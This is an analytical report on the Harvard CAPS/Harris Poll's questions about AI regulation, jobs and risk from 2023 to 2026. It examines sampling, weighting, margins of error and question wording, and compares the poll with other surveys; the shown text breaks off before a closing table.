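# Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll questions on AI regulation, jobs and risk since 2023

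## How the poll is made and when it has asked about AI

The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll is a monthly online survey of about 2,000 U.S. adults who say they are registered to vote. Harvard University's Center for American Political Studies (CAPS) runs it with two polling firms, The Harris Poll and HarrisX. Most of each survey covers the president's approval rating, the economy, elections and foreign policy. Some of the poll's trend charts go back to February 2017. In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the pollsters asked voters fifteen questions about artificial intelligence (AI). They asked about AI again in July, August and September 2026.

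Each monthly survey, called a wave, has its own sample and field dates. The pollsters publish the results in several forms. A press release summarizes selected answers in a line each. The key results are slides with charts and the pollsters' own headlines. The topline contains the full wording of each question and the overall percentages, and the crosstabs split those percentages by group, such as party, age or sex. Releases paraphrase the questions, so a reader with only the release often cannot tell whether two waves used the same wording.

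### The pollsters and their interests

Three people supervised the July 2023 wave, according to the key results from the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2023): Mark Penn, chairman of The Harris Poll; Dritan Nesho, chief executive of HarrisX; and Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard professor and director emeritus of CAPS. Penn is also chairman and chief executive of Stagwell, a marketing company listed on Nasdaq. Stagwell owns The Harris Poll and HarrisX, the firms that do the interviewing. It also issues the poll's press releases, several of which appear on HarrisX's *Our Partnerships* page.

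Stagwell has a commercial stake in AI. HarrisX sells research through its AskTheo AI product, and its clients include Fortune 100 companies. Two of the fifteen AI questions in July 2023 were about marketing, which is Stagwell's own business. The poll asked whether AI would make marketing and advertisements more relevant or worse, and whether it would destroy or spur creativity in marketing. The advertising trade press reported the answers, for example in MediaPost's *Sentiment Toward AI In Marketing Differs By Political Party*. None of this is evidence that the company's interests distorted a result, and some results are contrary to those interests, since majorities in the same wave were fearful of AI and wanted more regulation of it. Those interests are more likely to affect which questions the poll asks and how it words them.

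Stagwell also slightly overgeneralizes the findings when it repeats them. In a Stagwell newsletter on the July 2023 wave, Ray Day attributed the answers to "Americans", but the sample contained only registered voters, which excludes noncitizens and unregistered citizens.

### From interviews to percentages

For the July 2023 wave, the pollsters interviewed 2,068 people online on July 19 and 20 who said they were at least 18 and registered to vote. The method statement in the topline, Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll's *Monthly Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll* (2023), does not cover how the firms found these people. For a 2026 survey of teenagers and parents, HarrisX said it recruited through "a broad variety of professional, validated respondent panels". Such panels are normally opt-in, meaning that pollsters draw on people who have signed up to take surveys, often for a small reward. Nothing in the 2023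 method statement indicates random selection, so it is safest to treat the Harvard CAPS/Harris sample as opt-in.

Respondents never match the electorate exactly, so the pollsters weight the results, counting some respondents more than others. In 2023 they weighted by age within gender, region, race and ethnicity, marital status, household size, income, employment, education, political party and political ideology. In the July topline, 665 Republicans counted as 729 after weighting, or about 1.10 each, and 802 Democrats counted as 765, or 0.95 each. Other groups needed larger corrections. In the May 2023 crosstabs (Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, *Monthly Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll*, 2023), 804 men counted as 956, and 153 Hispanic voters counted as 261, or about 1.7 each.

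The pollsters also use propensity score weighting to adjust for conducting all the interviews online. Usually, a statistical model estimates how likely a person with given traits is to appear in an online sample, and the pollster weights people in inverse proportion to that likelihood. Someone half as likely to appear counts twice as much. The published statement does not describe the model. Weighting cannot add voters who are never online, and the nearest substitute is voters who rarely go online.

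This matters more for AI than for most subjects because people who take online surveys probably spend more time online than other voters of the same age, education and party, and so have had more chances to come across a chatbot. If so, the poll will overstate how many voters know or use AI, and weighting by demographics will not remove the error. In July 2023, for example, 28% of respondents said they had tried ChatGPT or another AI engine. The share among all registered voters may well have been lower, but the poll's data are not enough to estimate the difference.

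Two details of the weighting remain unclear. The footer on the 2023 tables describes the data as filtered on registered voters but "Weighted To The U.S. General Adult Population". Registered voters are older and better educated than adults as a whole, so the choice of target population makes some difference. HarrisX's 2026 description of its method also omits party and ideology, which were on the 2023 list, though it may simply be abbreviated. If the pollsters stopped weighting by party, a change between 2023 and 2026 on a question that divides Republicans from Democrats could partly reflect a different mix of the two in the sample.

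### How large a change has to be

The July 2023 key results do not include a margin of error, the range within which a result would usually vary by chance if the sample were random. For a percentage *p* from a random sample of *n* people, the standard formula for the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when *p* is one half, which for 2,068 people gives 1.96 × √(0.25/2,068), or about 2.2 percentage points. HarrisX reported ±2.2 points for another of its surveys, of 2,008 voters.

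The difference between two waves includes the sampling error of both. The July 2026 wave had 1,776 respondents and a margin of error of 2.3 points, and the September 2026 wave had 2,200 and a margin of 2.1. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.1 points. A shift of one or two points between those months could therefore easily be due to chance. Stagwell does not apply this standard in its press releases. It headlined its August 2026 release with a "slight improvement" in President Trump's approval, from 42% to 44%, although a change between the July and August samples needed to be a little over three points to stand out from chance.

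The margins of error are wider for groups within the sample. The July 2023 poll included 665 Republicans and 802 Democrats, so their margins were about 3.8 and 3.5 points, and a gap between the two parties had to exceed roughly five points to be statistically significant.

All these figures are minimums, partly because of the weighting. When some people count for 1.7 and others for less than one, the sample is only as precise as a smaller one, and the simple formula does not account for this. AP-NORC (2023), a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported a margin of ±4.1 points for an October 2023 survey of 1,017 adults. The simple formula gives 3.1, and the difference almost certainly reflects an allowance for weighting and sample design. HarrisX reported ±3.1 for a survey of 1,008 voters in August 2026, which is what the simple formula gives with no such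 allowance. If the July 2023 wave lost as much precision as AP-NORC's survey did, its margin would be about 2.9 points, though the actual loss could be smaller or larger.

The bigger difficulty is that the panel is opt-in. The margin-of-error formula assumes that respondents were selected at random, but panel members chose to join. By contrast, live interviewers for the Fox News poll of April 2023, described in Fox News' *Joe Concha predicts 'arms race' to weaponize artificial intelligence*, called 1,004 randomly selected registered voters on landlines and cellphones. Random polls have problems too, chiefly that most people do not answer, but chance determines who is contacted. If panel members think differently about AI from other voters with the same demographics, the resulting error will be just as large with 20,000 respondents as with 2,000, and the margin of error will not include it.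 Comparisons over time suffer less if the panel and the weighting stay the same, because subtracting one wave from another cancels out a constant bias.

### How the wording shapes the answers

Most of the poll's questions on AI are forced choices between two positions, with no "don't know" option. All fifteen in July 2023 took this form. Other questions in the same wave let voters say they were unsure, and 10% did so when asked whether the country was on the right track and 16% when asked to choose between Trump and Joe Biden. But in November 2021, according to the slides, the pollsters removed "don't know" from their questions on approval of the two parties.

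A question on another subject in the July 2023 wave shows how people answer a forced choice when they lack an opinion. The pollsters asked whether certain whistleblowers from the IRS, the US tax agency, were credible. The 54% of voters who had just said they had heard nothing about the whistleblowers had to answer anyway, and they split 49% to 51%. Among voters who had heard of them, 77% found them credible. The published total of 62% combines the two groups. In the same wave, 36% of voters had not heard of OpenAI or ChatGPT, and they too had to take a side on questions such as who should draft AI regulations. Some of their answers were surely real opinions about technology or government in general, but the percentages do not show how many.

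The wording of a forced choice can also favor one answer. One July 2023 question was whether AI regulations should emerge from the industry "so they don't destroy the promise of this technology" or from lawmakers in Washington. Only the industry option came with an argument in its favor. A fair version would have given a reason for both or for neither. The headline above the answers added to the problem. It said most voters think "this legislation should come from the industry", although the question was about regulations and industries do not pass legislation.

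Other questions are double-barreled, meaning they join two claims in one answer. In July 2023 voters judged whether it was a real benefit of AI that it "will eliminate some jobs but create better ones". A voter who expected the losses but not the better jobs could only reject the whole statement. In a similar item from July 2026, voters chose whether AI was more likely to "degrade society and create mass unemployment" or to create added value and productivity, according to Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll's release, *July Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026). Someone may well expect AI both to eliminate many jobs and to raise productivity, or to harm society without putting anyone out of work.

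### Surveys with similar names

HarrisX also polls on AI under its own name, and in July 2026 the two surveys appeared within days of each other. The Harvard CAPS/Harris release included in its headlines the finding that 82% of voters saw social dangers in AI. HarrisX's separate poll of 2,011 registered voters found that 56% had a favorable view of AI and 36% an unfavorable one, and the *New York Post* ran a story about the favorable majority. The results are compatible, since a person can like a technology and still see dangers in it. The headlines differed largely because the questions did, so the two polls do not belong in one trend line.

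Two other surveys are easy to mistake for this one. The first is the *Harris AI Poll* from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. It asked the American public and a group of technology experts how far they agreed with statements about AI, including one in favor of regulating it to protect consumers. Its public sample was of adults, while the Harvard poll interviews only registered voters. The second is the AP-NORC survey of October 2023, which was a joint project with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, according to UChicago News' *Poll finds bipartisan concern about use of artificial intelligence in 2024 elections*. The school has no connection with the Harris polling firm.

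### When the poll has asked about AI

The table lists waves whose published documents report answers on AI, and waves whose documents cover the month's findings but include no answers on AI. It is incomplete, so a missing month may have included AI questions, and the gap between July 2023 and July 2025 is not evidence that the pollsters stopped asking about AI.

| Field dates | Registered voters | AI subjects | Document |
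|---|---|---|---|
| July 19–20, 2023 | 2,068 | Awareness and use; dangers and benefits; jobs; regulation; election campaigns; marketing | Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, key results |
| July 6–8, 2025 | 2,044 | No AI findings reported | Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, release |
| August 20–21, 2025 | 2,025 | No AI findings reported | Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, release |
| July 11–12, 2026 | 1,776 | Use; slowing development; jobs and society; data centers; effect on vote choice | Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, release |
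| August 28–30, 2026 | 2,100 | AI as a problem or an answer for the economy; unemployment | HarrisX, release |
| September 26–28, 2026 | 2,200 | Use; effect on society, growth and jobs; slowing development; regulation and a new agency; data centers; cooperation with China; the president's handling of AI | HarrisX, release |

The two 2025 entries are based on press releases, including Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll's *August Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll* (2025). Press releases include only selected findings, so these entries show that Stagwell chose to report nothing on AI, but the toplines may still include a question or two about it. Both releases report dozens of findings on tariffs, immigration, Gaza and Ukraine, so AI was at most a minor topic in those months.

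The July 2023 wave, the only one of these before 2025, included fifteen questions about AI but left it off the list of national issues. When the pollsters asked voters to name the most important issues facing the country, they offered 27 named options, including cybersecurity, school safety and "political correctness / cancel culture". A voter who worried most about AI could only choose "other", which 2% of the sample chose. The low salience of AI in that wave is therefore partly a result of the list, and the poll cannot show how many voters would have picked AI if it had been an option.

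By September 2026 the pollsters were asking voters to rate the president on AI, as well as on inflation, immigration and crime. Only 37% approved of Trump's handling of AI, the same as for the economy and among his lowest ratings on any issue. A month earlier, Penn had said that voters wanted to hear from politicians about AI, inflation and fraud before the midterm elections.

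## Regulation and slowing AI development

July 2023 is the only Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll wave from 2023 to 2025 with documented questions on AI regulation. Most voters surveyed wanted more regulation of AI. Most also preferred that the industry draft the rules rather than lawmakers in Washington, but the wording of that question included an argument only for the industry's side.

A survey from three months earlier suggests that the preference for industry depended on having just two options. The Harris Poll (2023) interviewed people from April 7 to 10 about generative AI (systems that produce text or images). Among those who supported an oversight organization for it, 34% wanted an independent committee of industry experts, government officials and other stakeholders to be responsible, and 26% wanted the federal government. The July poll did not offer a mixed body, so anyone who wanted one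 had to choose between the industry and Washington. The majority for industry is therefore weak evidence that voters wanted companies to regulate themselves.

The 2025 Harvard CAPS/Harris releases add nothing on this subject. The *December Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll* (2025), which surveyed 2,204 voters on December 2–4, has findings on skilled-worker visas, drug boats and Venezuela but none on AI. Other polls did ask about the pace of AI development that year. The 2025 Axios Harris Poll 100, a different survey despite the name, found that 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Most respondents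 in both polls therefore favored caution before the Harvard poll asked its questions in July 2026, though few people would choose the less careful option in questions worded this way.

### The 2026 results

The pollsters' releases summarize the following answers.

| Wave | Position | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | We need to slow down the rush on AI | 67% |
| July 2026 | The US should slow AI development until there are stronger safeguards | 68% |
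| July 2026 | More likely to support a candidate who favors slowing down | 53% |
| September 2026 | Supports slowing AI development | 66% |
| September 2026 | Wants more regulation of AI | 58% |
| September 2026 | Favors a bipartisan agency to regulate AI | 74% |
| September 2026 | Puts such an agency ahead of competition with China | 66% |
| September 2026 | Likes the idea of US-China cooperation on AI | 57% |
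| September 2026 | Approves of President Trump's handling of AI | 37% |

The exact questions may have included arguments or alternatives that these summaries leave out. The releases also give few results by party on these subjects. In July, the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll found that majorities in every party wanted to slow down the rush on AI.

### Slowing down

The two July questions on slowing AI development were worded differently, but their results were only a point apart. One used the word "rush", which implies that the pace is already too fast. The other attached a condition, stronger safeguards, which gives a reason for the slowdown and makes it sound temporary. The similar results suggest that the wording made little difference here, although people who have just answered one question may answer the next the same way to be consistent.

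September's 66% is one or two points below the July figures, which is well within sampling error and so not evidence of a decline. It is reasonable to conclude that roughly two-thirds of voters supported slowing AI in both months. However, the questions were not worded identically, so a wording effect could have offset a real shift in opinion.

An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, which is close to the Harvard poll's figure. AP-NORC normally uses a randomly recruited panel, so the agreement is some reassurance that the Harvard result is not just a product of who joins opt-in panels. But AP-NORC's question was about the pace of AI, not what to do about it. A person could find the pace too fast and still oppose slowing down, for example because Chinese companies might not slow down too.

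None of the summaries specifies how the country would slow AI development, by how much or at what cost. "Slowing" could mean anything from extra safety tests to a ban on training larger models. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, tested some of these alternatives among 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they chose mandatory safety standards over a ban by 66% to 21%. The institute has an interest in showing that its preferred policy wins, but the 42-point drop in support for a ban is far too large to be chance. Many of the two-thirds who want to slow AI would probably also settle for strong safeguards without a slowdown if a question gave them that option.

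### Candidates and the president

In July 2026, 53% of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who favors slowing AI development, 15% said less likely and 31% said it would have no impact. The result shows which position is more popular, but it does not predict votes well. People asked about one issue at a time can easily say it would affect their vote, and many say so to show they approve of the policy. HarrisX got a similar result on a more obscure subject in August 2026, when 44% of voters said they would consider crossing party lines for a candidate who supported a bill on cryptocurrency regulation.

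In the Harvard poll of November 20–23, eight in ten midterm voters said they had voted for one party throughout. Asked for the most important factor in their choice, 23% named inflation and the cost of living, 10% democracy and 10% jobs. The release contains no figure for AI. A candidate's position on AI may still have mattered in primaries or in close races, where a small number of voters can decide the result.

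Trump's 37% approval on AI in September is also hard to interpret. Voters could disapprove because they thought Trump had regulated AI too little, because they thought he had regulated it too much, or because they disliked him in general. General dislike probably explains much of the result, since his overall approval was 44% in August and 39% in October, only somewhat higher than his approval on AI. The 37% therefore adds little to the evidence that voters want stricter rules.

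### What "bipartisan" adds to an agency

The largest majority in September's questions on AI policy was the 74% who favored a bipartisan agency. The trade publication MediaPost simplified this to support for "strong" regulation in its headline, *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), though an agency can have strong powers or hardly any.

The word "bipartisan" probably raised support for the agency, because voters like the two parties to work together. In the November wave, 79% said Trump should try to work with Democrats and 63% said Democrats should try to work with Trump. The word also removes the objection that the other party could control the agency. Democrats might reject an agency under Trump's control, and Republicans might reject one that a later Democratic president could use against companies they favor.

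The best way to measure the effect of the word "bipartisan" would be to ask a random half of the sample about "a bipartisan agency" and the other half about "a federal agency". Neither release reports such an experiment. The closest comparison is a January 2023 Monmouth University survey, which found 55% in favor of a federal agency regulating AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs (Stein-Perlman, 2023, *The public supports regulating AI for safety*). The 19-point difference cannot be attributed to that word alone, because the surveys are more than three years apart, their samples differ, and an agency modeled on the FDA suggests that products need approval before sale. A large 2026 survey of voters in political battlegrounds also suggests that an agency can be popular without the word. It found overwhelming support for a new federal agency to monitor and regulate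 AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, whose summary does not describe the agency as bipartisan.

Such an agency might not stay bipartisan. The Supreme Court has ruled that the president may hire and fire agency commissioners at will, so a president could presumably remove the other party's members from an AI commission. In the July 2026 poll, voters were almost evenly divided on the ruling, with 52% in favor, but 65% favored the exception the Court made for the Federal Reserve, whose members the president can remove only for cause. Some support for an AI agency may depend on a similar protection.

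### Why more people want an agency than want more regulation

Although 74% of voters want an agency to regulate AI, only 58% want more regulation. If the full sample was asked both questions, between 16% and 42% of voters favored the agency without choosing more regulation. The lower bound is 74 minus 58, and the upper bound is everyone who did not choose more regulation. A crosstab of the two questions would give the exact figure.

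These voters' answers may be consistent. "More" regulation means more than a person thinks exists now, and few people know how much there is. Someone who thinks the current amount is about right may still want one competent body in charge of it. Others may want better rules rather than more of them, or may like an agency because it is bipartisan but dislike the word "regulation".

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. This question separates people who are satisfied with current regulation from those who want less. Overall, 65% said too little, 26% about right and 8% too much. Among Republicans, 53% said too little and 39% about right, compared with 77% and 14% among Democrats. So most people who do not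 want more regulation are content with what exists. If the Harvard poll's 42% are similar, an agency could plausibly attract many of them. Even among the 84 respondents most positive about AI, 43% said the government had done too little, though the margin of error for a group that small is about 11 points.

Annenberg repeated the question in June and July, and 68% said "too little," up three points (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 2026). By the simple formula for sampling error, a change between the two samples had to be about 3.6 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the rise does not show that opinion changed.

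The share wanting action was higher in the Fox News poll of May 15–18, 2026. Of 1,002 registered voters, 40% called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent, a total of 77%. The pollsters drew the sample at random from a national voter file, so the poll is a useful check on the Harvard poll's panel. But a voter could call federal action urgent without wanting more regulation, for example if they wanted Congress to replace strict state laws with one lighter national standard. Annenberg found that only 52% wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead, which shows that the level of government matters to people's answers.

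### Competition and cooperation with China

AI companies and some politicians often argue that regulation would let China overtake the United States. The September 2026 wave tested this objection, and 66% of voters put a bipartisan agency ahead of competition with China. That is eight points below the 74% who favored the agency in a separate question, a difference too large to be chance. Mentioning China may have reduced support, though the two questions probably differed in other ways. Most supporters still seem to have kept their position when presented with a serious drawback.

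The 57% who liked the idea of US-China cooperation on AI are harder to reconcile with other polling. In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordinating, six in ten Republicans favored acting independently, and independents split evenly, which implies a roughly even division overall. One would expect cooperation with a rival to be less popular than cooperation with other countries in general, yet the Harvard figure is higher. The most likely explanation is that the Fox News question offered an alternative, "act independently", that appeals to many voters, especially Republicans, whereas respondents could say they liked the idea of cooperation without rejecting anything else. The 57% shows openness to talks but is a weak basis for predicting support for a binding agreement.

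### The same policies over several years

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has asked about AI policy more systematically, by briefing respondents and presenting arguments for and against each proposal before asking for a final recommendation. Its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered 3,610 registered voters from February 16 to 23. According to the report on the results, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, very large majorities of both parties endorsed seven proposals on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and on AI that makes potentially harmful decisions. Voters also favored an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects.

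The program asked about these policies again in July 2025. The questionnaire's briefing (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) covered the benefits and dangers of AI, including the chance that bad actors could use it to take down energy grids. Majorities in both parties again favored the policies. In the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 80% favored banning deepfakes in campaign ads, including 83% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats.

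Responses to the arguments help show how firm the support is. In 2025, 74% favored working toward a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without human control. Between 60% and 64% had found the arguments against the treaty convincing, and 74% to 81% the arguments in favor, according to CISSM, a center for security studies at the university. Most people saw merit in the objections, and most still supported the treaty. The Harvard poll's single questions cannot distinguish support that persists after people consider objections from a first reaction.

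Maryland's questions on safety tests also show how easily poll results can become hard to compare over time. In one of its surveys, 81% favored requiring AI programs to pass tests run by the government or an independent third party before general use, including 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats, according to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) questionnaire reduced the idea to one line, "require they first pass a government-designed test", which respondents could favor or oppose. Its introduction mentioned privacy, security and bias as reasons for the rules and gave no reason against them. A voter who liked testing at first but turned against it after hearing the objections would have counted as an opponent in the earlier survey and as a supporter in 2026.

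## Jobs and the economy

The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll's published documents for 2023 to 2025 contain questions on AI and jobs from two waves, July 2023 and October 2025. Other waves in those years may also have included such questions. All the questions in the table are about jobs in general, not the respondent's own job.

| Field dates | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others |
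|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 19–20, 2023 | AI advances will "mostly destroy jobs", not "mostly add new jobs to the economy" | 63% | 52% | 72% | 66% |
| July 19–20, 2023 | It is a real fear, not an overblown one, that AI could "cause massive unemployment" | 68% | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| July 19–20, 2023 | It is likely a real benefit that AI "will eliminate some jobs but create better ones" | 55% | 60% | 50% | 52% |
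| July 19–20, 2023 | It is likely a real benefit that AI "could help people be better at their jobs" | 62% | 69% | 58% | 58% |
| October 1–2, 2025 | AI will "make it even harder to get a job", not "lead to new opportunities" | 57% | 62% | 46% | 64% |

The 2023 figures come from the key results of the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2023), which have no breakdown by age. The 2025 figures come from the key results of the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2025). The pollsters call this poll their September wave, although they interviewed its 2,413 voters in October. The August 2025 release and *November Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll* (2025) contain no results on AI and jobs, although in August the pollsters asked whether President Trump's policies were creating jobs and whether official job numbers were reliable.

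In 2023, 63% of voters expected AI mostly to destroy jobs, and 55% thought it would eliminate some and create better ones. Those figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of voters gave both answers, which seem contradictory. These voters may have meant that the new jobs would be better but fewer, for example if AI replaced ten dull jobs with three interesting ones.

Experience with AI divided voters more than party did. Among those who had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool, 41% expected AI mostly to destroy jobs, compared with 72% of those who had not. Using AI may have reassured people, but those who tried these tools in their first eight months were probably already more enthusiastic about technology.

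The October 2025 wording leaned toward the pessimistic answer. "Even harder" implies that finding a job is already hard, so voters who were struggling to find one might agree even without much of a view on AI. The sample may also have included an unusually large share of such voters. In the same wave, 14% described themselves as unemployed and 54% as having a job, a far higher ratio of unemployed to employed people than in official statistics. Part of the excess is presumably homemakers, who had no option of their own in the list of answers.

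The youngest and oldest voters in that wave were the most pessimistic. The share who expected AI to make it harder to get a job was 63% at ages 18 to 24, 54% at 25 to 34 and 49% at 35 to 44. It was 56% at 45 to 54, 62% at 55 to 64 and 61% at 65 and over. Many of the youngest voters are looking for their first real job. Only 17% of the oldest group had a job, so most were judging other people's prospects. Women were more pessimistic than men, by 65% to 49%.

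### How the parties changed places

Democrats have probably replaced Republicans as the party more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In 2023 Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to expect AI mostly to destroy jobs. In October 2025 Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to make it harder to get a job. The questions differed, and wording can change a party gap. Even within the 2023 wave, the parties were only a point apart on whether massive unemployment was a real fear. But Republicans were also more negative in 2023 about both job benefits in the table, and Democrats were again more negative in August 2026.

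The most likely cause is the change of president. In July 2023, under Joe Biden, 51% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans thought the economy was on the right track. In October 2025, under Trump, 72% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats thought the economy was growing. Voters seem to apply their general view of the economy to questions about AI. Independents, who have less reason to do so, were about as pessimistic in 2025 (64%) as in 2023 (66%).

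### Growth and unemployment in 2026

In August 2026, 56% of voters called AI more of a problem for the economy than an answer to its problems, according to the release on the HarrisX site. The share was 63% among both Democrats and independents and 45% among Republicans. A voter can think AI is good for business without expecting it to solve the country's economic problems, so the question sets a high bar for AI. Stagwell's headline was that 56% "now" see AI as an economic problem, but the release has no earlier figure to show a change.

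In the same wave, 58% of respondents expected AI to leave tens of millions of people unemployed, and in September 60% did. With samples of 2,100 and 2,200, the margin of error for a change between the two polls is about 2.9 points before accounting for weighting, so the two-point rise could be due to chance.

In September, 55% of voters also expected AI to increase economic growth and productivity. If the whole sample answered both questions, between 15% and 55% of voters expected both growth and tens of millions of unemployed. The minimum is 15% because the shares for the two questions, 55% and 60%, add up to 115%.

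These expectations are compatible. Total output is the number of workers multiplied by the average output per worker. Suppose AI put 20 million of roughly 160 million workers out of work, a fall of 12.5%. Output would still grow if the remaining workers produced at least 15% more on average. If they produced 30% more, the economy would be about 14% larger, since 0.875 × 1.3 is about 1.14. A voter who expected this could reasonably call AI a problem for the economy and still predict growth, especially if they thought most of the gains would go to the owners of AI companies.

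In the July 2026 Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, 57% thought AI more likely to "degrade society and create mass unemployment" than to create added value and productivity. The question combined unemployment with a degraded society. It also presented unemployment and productivity as alternatives, so voters who expected both had to choose the outcome that seemed more likely or more important. The 57% therefore does not measure how many voters expected mass unemployment.

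### The country's jobs and one's own

In July 2026, 56% of employed voters believed that AI and automation did not currently put their own job at risk. Yet job loss was the danger of AI that voters named most often.

The results can be consistent without that explanation. If AI eliminated 20 million jobs, only one in eight workers would lose theirs. Up to 44% of employed voters, depending on how many were unsure, thought their job was at risk, which is a much larger share. The questions also covered different people and periods. Retirees could give a view on unemployment but not on their own job, and a job that is safe "currently" may not be safe in ten years.

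But timing does not explain the whole gap. In March 2023, Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) found that most adults expected businesses to use AI to replace people rather than to make them more productive, but most people working for pay did not think AI would do their own job within the next decade. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar contrast in April 2025. Workers know which parts of their own job a computer would struggle with, but they know much less about other people's jobs. Some may also be overconfident.

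The share of workers who worry about AI depends partly on what the question includes. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults how worried they were about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. It found that 28% were very or somewhat worried, but 30% of the sample was not working. Among those with a job, the worried share was therefore about 40%, including roughly half of working Democrats and three in ten working Republicans. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac survey, only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could make their job obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. Much of the difference is probably because the Annenberg question included reduced hours, which are more common and less drastic than having one's job disappear.

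### What other answer options reveal

Two surveys from July 2025 show how much a "not sure" option matters. Marist Poll (2025) interviewed adults on July 17–21 and found that 67% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while 33% expected the reverse. Fewer than 1% had no opinion. Two days later, Napolitan News Service (2025) began asking 1,000 registered voters online whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminates "over the long term". Only 42% said no, 24% said yes and 34% were not sure.

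Among the Napolitan voters who were not unsure, 64% said no, close to Marist's 67%, although the results look far apart when unsure voters are included. Perhaps a third of the public had no firm view. Marist's question, like most of Harvard's, offered two answers, and these people split between them.

Results differ when a poll offers a middle option. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let adults say that AI would not make much difference to the number of job opportunities. In March 2026, 18% chose that answer, while 70% expected a decrease and 7% an increase. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults about the next 20 years, and 71% expected fewer jobs while 5% expected more.

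By contrast, 37% of voters in the July 2023 Harvard poll said AI would mostly add jobs. Opinion has become more negative since then, but that cannot be the main reason for the difference, because only 5% expected more jobs when Pew asked in August 2024. Many of the Harvard respondents who chose "add jobs" probably expected little change and picked it because the other answer was "destroy jobs".

### Which measures have changed

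None of Harvard's job questions from 2023 or 2025 appears in the same form in the 2026 releases. In 2023, 68% called massive unemployment a real fear, and in August 2026, 58% expected tens of millions of unemployed. The ten-point difference doesn't show that concern fell, since a voter can fear something without expecting it. Marist's questions from 2023 and 2025 also differ too much to show a trend. The table below lists pollsters that have asked about the same subject at least twice, in the same or apparently the same terms.

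| Survey | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will decrease job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Employed adults who fear AI will make their own job obsolete | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| Napolitan News Service | Concerned about AI taking American workers' jobs | 70% (July 2025) | 77% (December 2025) |
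| Napolitan News Service | AI will not create more jobs than it eliminates | 42% (July 2025) | 49% (December 2025) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to more jobs | 5% (August 2024) | 5% (June 2026) |
| HarrisX, for the Harvard poll | AI will create tens of millions of unemployed people | 58% (August 2026) | 60% (September 2026) |

The 14-point rise in the share expecting fewer job opportunities is the clearest evidence that people have become more pessimistic. It is several times larger than chance would produce in national samples of ordinary size. The rise came while the share of adults who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, which counts against the idea that people stop worrying about jobs once they try AI. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation, at 81%.

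Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reported that the share of people who feared for their own jobs also rose, by nine points. Even if only 600 employed adults had answered each poll, a change of about five points would have been statistically significant.

In the Napolitan series, concern about AI taking American workers' jobs was 68% in June 2023 and 70% in July 2025, a difference that could easily be chance. It then rose to 77% by December 2025, and that seven-point increase exceeds the margin of error for a change, which is about four points. Most of the increase was in the share who were "somewhat concerned," which rose from 36% to 41%, while the "very concerned" share rose from 34% to 36%, according to the Napolitan News Service toplines.

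The share of voters who were unsure whether AI will create more jobs than it eliminates fell from 34% to 24%, while "no" rose by seven points and "yes" by three. Among voters with an opinion, about 64% said no in both months. Most likely, many unsure voters made up their minds and split in roughly the same proportions as everyone else.

Harvard's nearly flat result between August and September 2026 is consistent with these trends. Quinnipiac's 14-point rise took eleven months, an average of about 1.3 points a month. Even if opinion were still changing that fast, two Harvard polls a month apart would be unlikely to detect it.

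## Misinformation, data centers and whether AI helps society

The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll has published little on AI and misinformation. In July 2023 the pollsters asked one direct question about it and two about AI in presidential campaigns, but none about faked images or video. Their releases for December 2023, September 2024 and October 2024 contain no AI findings, though the pollsters may have asked more questions than they published. Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll's *October Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll* (2024) came out three weeks before a presidential election and has dozens of results on the campaign.

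The table shows answers on dangers, campaigns and advertising from the key results of the July 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll. "Tried" means the voter had tried ChatGPT or another AI engine.

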